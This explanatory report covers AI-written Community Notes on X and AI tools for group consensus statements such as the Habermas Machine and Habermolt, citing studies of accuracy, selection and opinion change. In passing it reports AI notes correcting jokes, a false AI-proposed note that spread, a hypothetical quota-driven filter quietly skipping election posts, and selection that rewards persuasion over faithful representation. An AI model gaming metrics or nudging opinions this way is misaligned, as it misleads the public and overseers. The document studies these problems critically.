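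X sorts the available posts into four feeds. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day for which several users have requested a note. The largest contains about 24,400, and a post can enter it on a single weak sign of doubt, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Posts reach the largest feed at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten for the smallest, but far fewer of them need a note. To get access, an account must have at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the past 90 days.

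### How the Community Writer selects its notes

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X itself. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for the company, stopped changing its software for four weeks in June 2026 so that they could measure it. It works like this:

1. A neural network called the Notable Post Model estimates whether a post will end up with a Helpful note, based on its content, its author and how users have reacted. The program drops posts with poor prospects, including those that too few people will see.
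2. Two language models research the remaining posts on the web and on X. One is Grok 4.20, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training for this task. Each writes up to three drafts or declines to write any.
3. ClaimOpinion scores the drafts, and the program keeps the best one from each model.
4. Several filters, called rejectors, check these drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful on this particular post. Another compares it with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a photo is old, for example, a cited page has to show the same photo.
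5. The program submits a note that passes, usually CN Grok's if both do.
6. Once a note has three ratings, a deletion model begins estimating its chances, and the program withdraws notes that are unlikely to reach Helpful status.

The table shows how many posts got through each stage. The rows overlap because a post can move from a larger feed to a smaller one as more users question it.

| Feed | Posts received | Passed the Notable Post Model | Drafts written | Note submitted | Helpful note |
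|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

On the largest feed, 11.7 percent of the posts with drafts led to a submitted note. The rest were stopped by the rejectors or by a minimum ClaimOpinion score, which the program sets higher for larger feeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three drafts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 11.7 percent of notes average 1.68. By this rough measure, the filters are about twice as selective as the choice among drafts.

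Picking the best of three drafts can improve the wording, sources or facts in a note on one post. The filters instead choose among notes on different posts, and a well-written note can fail because the post was a joke or because good sources don't exist yet. The Community Writer's selection is therefore mostly about which posts to correct, rather than which version of a correction to use.

X trained CN Grok on data about which notes people had found helpful, much as Li and colleagues had proposed. This should make good drafts more common, so there is less to gain from generating a hundred and choosing among them. But if the training has also taught the model a bad habit that raters like, all three drafts may share it, and choosing among them won't help.

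In the Community Writer, ClaimOpinion gives each note a single score, whereas Supernotes predicts how raters with different viewpoints will react to a draft. Cross-group approval affects the ClaimOpinion score only indirectly, because the training data included which notes had reached Helpful status. The program first separates ratings by viewpoint at the deletion stage, when it has real ratings from people with negative, neutral and positive rater factors.

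Revised notes contributed little. If a submitted note had not reached Helpful status after one or three hours, the program could draft a revision. It drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, submitted a revised note on 1,363 of them, and got a Helpful note on 78.

### What the June results can and cannot show

During the four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached Helpful status, while its notes received 22 percent of all ratings. These shares imply that its notes reached that status about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. It also produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as other writers did, partly because notes stop collecting ratings once the program deletes them.

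These results do not show how much the best-of-three step contributed. Miller and colleagues do not report a test in which the Community Writer submitted a random draft instead of the one ClaimOpinion selected, and the other writers worked under different conditions. For example, the Community Writer often proposed its note first, and an early note has more time to collect ratings and views. It was first on 60 percent of the posts where someone else also proposed a note, not counting notes it later deleted, and on 95 percent when compared only with other AI accounts.

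The Community Writer and other AI accounts also choose posts differently, though not always in the Community Writer's favour. Other AI accounts wrote 64 percent of their notes on posts from the smallest feed, which has the highest share of posts that need a note. The Community Writer mostly used larger feeds, but its success rate among notes with enough ratings for a verdict was slightly higher than that of the other AI accounts. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

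X could easily run the missing test. The program submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in four weeks, so submitting a randomly chosen draft on a tenth of them would provide about 4,000 cases. If choosing drafts with ClaimOpinion raises the success rate from 10 to 11.5 percent, the test would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, and Miller and colleagues attribute much of the increase to AI writers. This is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. In June, 42 percent of the posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues conclude that people saw no need for an alternative. In some cases, perhaps no human contributor had noticed the post, or someone saw an existing note and worked on another post instead. Another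 30 percent had no AI proposal, so human writers still covered many posts that the AI accounts missed.

### Evidence from other AI writers

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok to research each post, then GPT-5-mini to decide whether it needed a note and to write a single draft. The program checked the draft's links, length and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it. The test therefore measures how well one draft and some filters work without choosing among several candidates. Bakker has also written papers with X's Community Notes team, so the study isn't completely independent.

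The researchers compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. The table gives the average share of Helpful ratings per note:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better than the human notes with left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but the result for right-leaning raters is fragile. After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker found an advantage of about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. In their main model, the advantage extends from a rater factor of about −1 on the left to about +0.55 on the right, and raters further to the right prefer the human notes.

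The AI notes nevertheless reached Helpful status less often, at 13.1 percent against 18.0 percent for human notes. AI accounts could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, Li and Bakker found almost equal success rates, 27.9 percent for AI notes and 27.0 percent for human ones. When people rated an AI note and a human note on the same post differently, they preferred the AI note 54.4 percent of the time. The AI notes seem to have been slightly better, but not by enough to make up for being posted later.

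The R Street Institute found a much larger difference when it counted all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Of 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, 18.0 percent reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. The choice of posts probably explains much of this gap. In Li and Bakker's study, human notes on posts that an AI writer had also chosen had a success rate of 18.0 percent, about twice the human average in the R Street data. R Street's human total also includes notes that say a post is not misleading, which AI accounts can't submit.

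R Street's other measure counts only notes with a final verdict. Of these, 88.8 percent of notes from AI accounts were Helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of notes from people. This measure excludes the roughly three quarters of notes that stay at Needs More Ratings, many because only one side liked them. An account can also improve its figure by deleting weak notes before they are rated Not Helpful. The study estimates that 7,040 AI notes had received too little attention, and that about 6,200 of them would become Helpful with enough ratings. The second estimate is optimistic because it assumes the notes people skipped are as good as the ones they rated.

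Both studies found that AI writers often correct things that don't need correcting. In the R Street data, half of the Not Helpful ratings on AI notes included the reason "note not needed", compared with 42 percent for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Nathan Young writes in *World's First AI Community Note* that his bot was also showing too many mediocre notes, so he added stricter filters. His program opens each cited page and checks that the text supports the note. Generating more candidate notes would not have solved his problem, because a joke doesn't need a correction, however good the note is.

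A bad note can do harm even if it never reaches Helpful status. In an article on AI fact-checkers, Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that a recent MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

### X as the main author

*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, November 2025) reported that the most prolific contributor since 1 September was a bot, with 1,143 notes. Half a year later, eight bots wrote half of the notes, according to *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* in Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Indicator believed at the time that hobbyists and researchers ran the bots.

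The release of the Community Writer's code and paper in autumn 2026 showed that X ran most of these bots. In *Briefing*, DiResta and Indicator's editors (2026) counted six accounts that used the Community Writer. In September 2026, these accounts wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes and 55 percent of all notes that reached Helpful status. Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from the company to users, but DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has now taken back much of that power.

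They also doubt that X's notes are better than other people's. About 9 percent of X's notes reach Helpful status when deleted notes are counted, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some prolific human writers. The company's main advantage is scale. In June, it drafted notes about 240,000 times to get roughly 3,600 Helpful ones. To do the same, an outside operator would have to pay for Grok and for access to posts on X.

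Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses only the public API and faces the same admission checks, quotas and scoring formula as any other AI writer. Its code is open source, and users still decide which notes everyone sees. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that people clearly value notes from AI. These are good answers to the suspicion that X favors its own notes, but they don't remove the difference in resources.

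Human raters also have no control over what the company's software leaves out. Raters on the other side can keep a slanted note from reaching Helpful status, but they have nothing to rate if the Notable Post Model drops a post or a rejector discards a draft. Before the operators were known, the R Street Institute warned that a few large AI writers could introduce a consistent bias. People who notice that a note is missing can still write it themselves.

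### Election falsehoods

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built a bot that uses the API to write notes about them (*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026). The bot looks for note requests about US elections and uses several models to sort posts, draft notes and check each other's output. DiResta approves each note before submission. Evidence was hard to find because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Officials often explain incidents in Facebook or X posts that the bot can't necessarily read, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information.

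A well-sourced note may still fail to reach Helpful status. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, an influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its vote counts, as evidence of fraud against candidate Spencer Pratt. Human and AI writers proposed corrections, but none reached Helpful status. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, points out that the evidence was clear. County records contradicted the claim, the Associated Press had explained how its feed worked, and a federal prosecutor had investigated and found nothing. Better wording might have helped a little, but she blames the failure on partisan raters.

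NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, examined X posts that made false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. It found that 93.1 percent had no visible Community Note, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. X did not respond to AFP's request for comment. The figure combines human and AI notes. It also combines posts where every proposed note failed with posts that had no proposed notes. NewsGuard chose the posts itself, so the percentage may not apply to election falsehoods in general.

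Two days before the election, Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quoted a similar judgement by Will Oremus in The Atlantic. He called Community Notes "stubbornly incapable of addressing most election-related falsehoods", even with AI writers.

The quota gives operators a reason to avoid such posts. Suppose an AI account has a hit rate of 20 percent on ordinary posts and 2 percent on election posts, and writes half of its notes on each. Its overall hit rate is 11 percent, which allows 80 notes a day. If the operator stops submitting notes on election posts, the limit rises to 500. There is no evidence that X or anyone else has done this deliberately, but a filter trained to predict Helpful status could learn to reject notes on election posts without anyone intending it.

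## Consensus statements in public deliberation

Governments, councils and polling organizations also use AI to find where large groups of people agree. Few of them use it to search for a statement that everyone will accept, and most of the platforms they use apply it to a simpler task.

Polis and Remesh rank statements that participants wrote and voted on, so the top statement is in a participant's own words and has received real votes. The organizers of Waves, a pilot project with UK councils, described a plan to use Remesh in The MJ, a local-government magazine. They would collect ideas and votes from as many residents as possible, and a randomly selected panel of 100 people would then discuss the problem in depth.

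Other tools sort and summarize what people write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives examples from the United States. The government programme Engaged California used AI in a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. A summary only has to report what people said, so nobody needs to approve it, but it can leave things out. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into a general category or drops them.

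An organizer can produce a single draft without a special platform by pasting the contributions into a chatbot, asking for a statement and editing the result.

### Which platforms select by predicted approval

The Habermas Machine writes many candidate statements and selects among them by predicted approval, but its published results all come from DeepMind's own studies. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has published code for a similar process, in which Google's Gemini models write propositions based on survey answers and a "Simulated Jury" predicts how far the participants would agree with each one. Jigsaw suggests testing the top propositions in a later poll of real people. An optional last step rewrites them in simpler language. Organizers who use it should run the jury again, because the earlier predictions apply only to the original wording.

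Jigsaw lists two case studies alongside the code. What Could BG Be? is a month-long consultation for the 25-year plan of Warren County, Kentucky, in which residents contributed their own ideas. We the People is a national survey about freedom and equality. Jigsaw doesn't say that the simulated jury chose the statements in either case.

So Habermolt, the website where AI agents rank candidate statements for their users, is the only public platform that clearly selects statements by predicted approval. No public body appears to have acted on a statement selected this way. Warren County comes closest, but the AI's documented role there was to process residents' ideas.

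In September and October 2025, the Napolitan Institute, a private polling organization, ran a public deliberation called We the People with Jigsaw. It had 2,409 participants, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts, according to a column by the organizer in Townhall (2026). Participants answered questions in their own words and, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, voted on statements that AI had generated from everyone's contributions. In April 2026 the institute published 27 of these statements as a declaration of shared American ideals. Power 107's *AI polling* reported that most of them had over 80 percent agreement.

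Those are real votes, so they are better evidence than any prediction. But 80 percent is an average over all participants, and a group that makes up a fifth of the country could reject a statement with that score. The institute's founder, Scott Rasmussen, said that all but one of the statements were opposed in at least one congressional district. With five people per district, we can learn very little from this. Even if a statement had 80 percent support in every district, at least three of the five randomly chosen people would disagree with it in about 6 percent of districts, or about 25, by chance.

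At the launch, a woman in the audience objected that these were "very general, feel-good kinds of claims" and asked how people would line up on gun control or immigration. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which doesn't answer her question. Some of the statements do take a side, such as one that defines equality as equal opportunity and "not a guarantee of the same results". Others, such as "Freedom is the power to make your own choices and control your own life", would be little help in deciding on a law.

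### The virtual citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss a public question and make recommendations. In April and May 2023, DeepMind held a virtual assembly with the Habermas Machine as mediator. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit experienced in running such assemblies, recruited 200 participants representative of the UK population.

The groups met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Tessler and colleagues gave every group the same nine questions, on immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, free childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet. The groups had about 20 minutes per question for writing, rating and criticizing. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, so it tested only the discussion phase of a normal assembly.

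As in DeepMind's other experiments, participants endorsed the statements strongly and preferred the revised versions, and groups ended up less divided. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, the share in favour of reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

The 200 participants formed roughly 40 groups of about five, and each group produced its own statement on each question. The researchers did not combine these statements, so the assembly had no joint recommendation for a government to accept or reject. The assembly is good evidence that the method works with a representative sample, but it doesn't show how an assembly would behave if a real decision depended on its text.

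### Habermolt's AI representatives

Habermolt is designed to include people who don't have time to take part, by having agents take part for them. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent. Users set how often their agent looks for new discussions, and the agent joins those where it rates its memory of the user's views as sufficient. It can therefore vote in discussions that its user has never heard of. Users can also connect an outside agent.

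The main safeguard is that users can correct anything their agent does, but Low and colleagues found that few do. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. This is a concern because the opinions the agents wrote from memory were suspiciously alike, so they may not have represented every user accurately. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the builders suggest that people don't check because nothing depends on the outcome. If so, users might check more often when a council is going to act on the result.

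Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the same opinions, using ten of the site's discussions. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each statement with a single draft by Gemini 3 Flash and decided which one better represented each agent's user. They also rated how close the statement was to a usable policy, from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the ten methods:

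| Method | Beats the single draft, GPT | Beats the single draft, Claude | Usable policy, GPT | Usable policy, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single draft, prompt asks for specifics | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Fifteen drafts by one model, ranked by the agents | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Habermolt's live process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary candidate search, and it did worse than a single draft with both judges. Generating many candidates and selecting one therefore doesn't automatically beat one good attempt. Part of the reason may be that the prompt asked for fifteen distinct policy directions, which made the drafts varied, but perhaps none of them did enough to include everyone. The live process, in which many agents propose candidates over several weeks after reading each other's opinions, did much better.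 However, no people rated any of these statements, and the comparison covered only ten discussions.

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical, because naming a deadline or a responsible body will lose some supporters. The GPT judge's results fit this well, but the Claude judge's fit it much less well, since that judge preferred the specific draft to the ordinary one 87 percent of the time, nearly as often as it preferred the live winner. The builders do say their process tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to. They suggest having a model rewrite the winner to be more specific, but users might not approve of the new version.

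### What an organizer has to decide

The first decision is the size of the groups. DeepMind tested groups of up to five, for which human mediators can still write statements that compete with the AI's. A current language model can read a thousand opinions at once, far too many for anyone to turn into a fair statement by hand. But in their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement based on a thousand opinions included some that nobody had expressed.

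One proposal is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage.

How minorities fare depends on how much weight the statements give them. If 30 percent of residents oppose a plan and residents are assigned to tables at random, that 30 percent would still count at the end as long as every statement gave opponents their proportional weight, as the first statements in DeepMind's small groups did on average. If every statement followed the majority instead, opponents would determine the statements of about 5 of the 100 tables and almost certainly none of the ten clusters. Also, if the predictor works only from the tables' statements from the second stage on, its scores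 no longer estimate any particular person's approval.

A final vote by all participants would reveal both problems. The Habermas Machine has participants rank the finalist statements, whereas on Habermolt the agents do all the ranking. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that people should always ratify the text and be able to veto it. The vote takes each person a few minutes, and the organizer can publish each group's result instead of a prediction.

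Participants can criticize a statement in several ways. Habermas Machine participants write a critique of the whole statement, while Habermolt users can only object indirectly, by editing their own agent's opinion, ranking or proposals. Zaghouani suggests letting people challenge individual clauses, with three challenges per round and up to two more for people whose views are underrepresented. The program would trace a clause to its source by removing one person's contribution, regenerating the statement and checking whether the clause disappeared. This would require many repetitions because a language model's wording varies between runs. Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal on a real group.

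The organizer also has to decide whether to publish disagreement next to the agreed text. Tessler and colleagues say that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Zaghouani would require every candidate to include a line naming the remaining conflicts. It makes sense to apply this requirement before candidates enter the pool, because otherwise a candidate without the line might get a higher predicted rating and win.

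Finally, somebody controls the prompt and the scoring formula. In the Habermolt comparison, asking the same model for specifics raised the GPT judge's policy rating from 1.8 to 3.9, a much larger effect than any voting method had. The framing of the question matters too. Habermolt's builders point out that a parent asked about children's mental health online will lean towards banning social media for under-15s, but will lean against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

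The scoring formula can be just as decisive. Zaghouani would combine predicted endorsement with other goals:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage of all views + γ × coverage of minority views − δ × omitted criticism

Suppose two statements differ only in endorsement (0.80 and 0.74) and coverage of minority views (0.3 and 0.6). The first wins only if γ is less than a fifth of α, so whoever sets the weights can choose the winner. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree in writing on limits for the weights before the discussion begins. The same document could fix the prompts and questions. Public bodies may find such rules hard to enforce because, as Weinberg notes, they often depend on private suppliers and seldom have the staff to audit them. These tools also have no established international standard.

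### Reasoning together or agreeing on a text

Participants in a Habermas Machine session never talk to each other. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system puts too much value on agreement, makes participation private, and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions.

Zaghouani summarizes a related argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus. On this reading, people need some consensus before they can reason together properly, but consensus isn't the goal of the discussion. A system that maximizes endorsement may then produce a popular text without the exchange of reasons that was supposed to justify it.

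DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* argues on practical grounds against letting AI make sense of participants' opinions or lead their discussion. The organization, which works on citizens' assemblies, values them partly because they give people practice in listening, giving reasons and working through conflict. It believes that handing these tasks to AI removes the activity that makes an assembly worth holding. It does not object to AI that transcribes or translates, and it thinks an AI-written first summary may be worth using even though people lose some practice.

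In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues base their reply on three goals that the political scientist James Fishkin considers hard to achieve together: wide participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation. A citizens' assembly does well on the last two but has room for only a few people, so everyone else affected by the decision is left out. Tessler and colleagues see this as a drawback of meeting face to face.

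There is still little evidence on participation. In We the People, thousands of Americans answered questions and voted on AI-written statements, but they did not negotiate a shared text. Habermolt could in principle include any number of people, but so few users check their agents that it's doubtful how much they are participating.

The reply is stronger on equality. Nobody can dominate a Habermas Machine session by talking more, every simulated ballot counts the same, and the revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share. But equal ballots are fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone, which Tessler and colleagues say still needs testing for different parts of the population. People over 65, for example, were underrepresented in the training data.

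They concede most on the quality of deliberation. The Habermas Machine was not built to give people better information, and written exchanges through a machine may do little to build trust or empathy. They suggest adding AI assistants that explain the issue or help people put their views into words. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about the issue and other people's views, and almost never reported unwanted pressure. These answers are encouraging, but people can feel they have learned a lot without getting better at discussing politics.

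Tessler and colleagues also cite a Stanford platform where people talk to each other by video and software moderates. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as those with a human moderator. The result supports using AI in deliberation, but it is also compatible with the critics' view that people should do the reasoning together.

Their best answer to the charge of forced consensus is that the statement is only a proposal. People can accept it as a basis for further discussion without fully agreeing with it, or reject it. This answer works if a discussion follows. A council could give a selected statement to a panel like the one planned for Waves, whose members could debate and rewrite it. If the council adopts the statement directly, the critics' objection still applies.

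Nobody has measured whether using the Habermas Machine makes people better or worse at deliberating. DemocracyNext admits that research on AI and the loss of deliberative skills is at an early stage, and it mostly reasons from what seems plausible. An experiment could randomly assign people to a Habermas Machine session, a moderated conversation or no discussion, then have them discuss a new question without AI a few weeks later. The no-discussion group matters because most people are never invited to a citizens' assembly, so a session with the machine might be their only practice.

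## What reading a chosen statement does to opinions

People who approve of a group statement may have already held its view, or the statement may have persuaded them. Suppose statement A matches the existing views of 62 out of 100 residents and changes nobody's mind, while statement B matches the views of 50 and persuades another 15. If residents are surveyed after reading the statements, A gets 62 percent approval and B gets 65.

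A predictor trained on such surveys learns to score B higher. DeepMind's predictors use what a person wrote before seeing any statement to estimate how that person will judge a statement after reading it. If some arguments or phrasings regularly change people's minds, the predictor can learn to give higher scores to statements that use them. The search then selects for persuasion as well as for matching the opinions people already hold. Community Notes raters also judge a text after reading it, but notes are meant to persuade, as long as they are correct.

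Approval doesn't always mean belief, either. A participant could endorse a statement as the fair result of the process and still disagree with it.

People even approve of texts that misrepresent them. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write down political opinions, had an AI model write its own version of each, and let the writers edit it. The writers preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time, and in about half of these cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI versions. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Researchers therefore have to ask people about the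 issue itself, before and after they read a statement, to find out whether it matched their views or changed them.

### Opinion change in the Habermas Machine studies

In their 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high" just before and just after the whole session, which usually covered three issues. For the first issue, the second rating came about half an hour after the group had finished with it.

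The main measure, group agreement, is the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other. It is 20 percentage points if five people split three to two, and 60 if they split four to one.

| Participants | Change in group agreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, first set of groups | +8.6 points | 1.9 |
| Habermas Machine, second set | +9.3 points | 1.5 |
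| Habermas Machine, third set | +5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Only rated one another's opinions | −0.5 points | 1 |

One person changing sides in a group of five makes a difference of 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points corresponds to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

The last row comes from 372 people in 75 groups who wrote opinions and then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Like the other groups, they answered the same questions twice and learned what others in their group thought, so neither of these can explain the convergence by itself. But they wrote no critiques, and they read several amateur paragraphs instead of polished statements addressed to everyone.

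The critiques may not have been necessary for opinions to converge. In an experiment without critiques, where human mediators competed with the machine, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence on the questions where the human's statement won. This suggests that a mediated statement can bring opinions closer whether a human or a machine writes it. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants had also read a machine-written statement on those questions.

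People who strongly endorsed the final statement also ended up closer to where the rest of their group had started. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift their opinions. But people may equally have liked the statement more because they had already moved toward the group's view.

Participants' reports suggest that much of the approval came from how the statements were worded and how well they fit people's existing views. Participants said their view was unchanged after 60.3 percent of discussions and closer to the group's after 30.1 percent. Yet 66.6 percent of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27 percent of cases, people preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of view. This interpretation assumes that people notice when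 their views change, which they may not.

### Did people simply follow the majority?

Most groups started out divided. In these groups, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, even though the revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group.

To test whether people had just absorbed the view they saw most often, Tessler and colleagues calculated the share of statements read by each group that leaned towards its majority. Groups with a higher share did not move significantly further towards the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07). The researchers conclude that the contents of the statements caused the shift, rather than exposure to the majority's view.

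This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If the statements' contents were responsible, one might also expect majority-leaning statements to shift opinions more, and they didn't. But the researchers estimated each statement's lean from text embeddings, and for people's own opinions these estimates had a correlation of only 0.64 with the positions people reported. Errors of this size can easily hide a weak relationship.

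Opinion shifts in the virtual citizens' assembly favored positions from more than one political camp, which counts against a simple left-wing or right-wing bias in the model. Besides the shift on prisons, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 percent, for encouraging national pride from 42 to 57, for a higher minimum wage from 77 to 85, and for reaching net zero emissions from 75 to 80. The evidence for the last three was marginal.

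But all five shifts were towards agreeing with the position as worded, and a writing model that tends to affirm whatever it is asked about could produce the same pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" also moved that way, and found no significant relationship (coefficient 0.11, p = 0.15). The estimate is positive and the measure is as rough as before, so the test makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

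### Possible causes of the convergence

Asking people the same question twice can be enough to bring their answers closer together. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, in which people read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Thousands of other people answered the survey twice without deliberating. The variance of this group's answers, a measure of how far apart they are, increased on 2 of 71 questions in the first poll and 1 of 44 in the second, and typically fell by 6 to 7 percent. Researchers who compared answers before and after deliberation without a comparison group could mistake this fall for an effect of deliberation.

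Thinking about the issue for a few minutes also changes some answers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to three ways of spending seven minutes before a group discussion. Before the discussion began, 17.4 percent of those who watched an unrelated video changed their rating of a policy, compared with 23.0 percent of those who wrote answers to questions about their own reasoning and 30.1 percent of those who talked to a chatbot designed to ask neutral questions. By the end of the discussion, average movement was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 0.79, 0.76 and 0.73 points on a seven-point scale. Reflection seems to have affected when people changed their ratings more than how far they moved. In DeepMind's comparison, participants in both conditions wrote an opinion, but only the Habermas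 Machine groups also wrote a critique, which involves extra reflection.

One possible explanation is that people change their minds because they hear new arguments, as defenders of deliberation would hope. In a third poll, Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even when the analysis included only members who had said nothing on the topic. The relationship was stronger where speakers supported their positions with examples, but the novelty of their points made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that well-supported reasons may matter more than unfamiliar ones. A group statement can supply well-supported reasons by putting everyone's best points in one place.

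Better writing could have a similar effect without adding any reasons. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, but was not significant where those impressions had changed little. Part of the 2.87 points may be due to weak originals, because AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own text was poor. The result is still a serious problem for DeepMind's comparison, in which participants in one condition read people's own paragraphs and those in the other read text by a trained model.

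A dissenter may also infer from the label "group statement" that the others have settled on a view. People who read the others' opinions directly did not converge, but several conflicting paragraphs are a weaker sign of agreement than one text presented as the whole group's view. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a letter to Science. They argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and saw it as objective, according to a research group's summary, MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025). The participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements.

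A small experiment in Hebrew found no sign that people defer to a partner because it is an AI. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, told participants in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot. After reading a partner's paragraphs, people changed 21.2 percent of their yes-or-no answers if the partner was human and 18.4 percent if it was a bot. After a live conversation, the figures were 23.6 and 19.2 percent. With 50 people per condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, and the study can't show how many because it had no condition in which people just answered twice. Neither kind of partner claimed to speak for a group.

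The remaining explanation is pressure to agree. Habermas Machine participants wrote in private and almost never reported unwanted pressure, so open social pressure is unlikely. But they may have guessed that the researchers hoped for agreement, which is easier to guess in a session built around a shared statement than in one where people only rate opinions.

### An experiment that separates the causes

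A researcher could separate most of these causes by adding them one at a time. New participants would rate their position on an issue, be randomly assigned to one of six conditions, and rate their position again. The results here are invented, and show average movement towards the winning statement's position on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What participants do between the two ratings | Movement |
|---|---|
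| Read an unrelated text | 1.0 |
| Write about their own reasons for the same length of time | 1.5 |
| Read a plain list of the winner's arguments, labelled as one person's | 3.0 |
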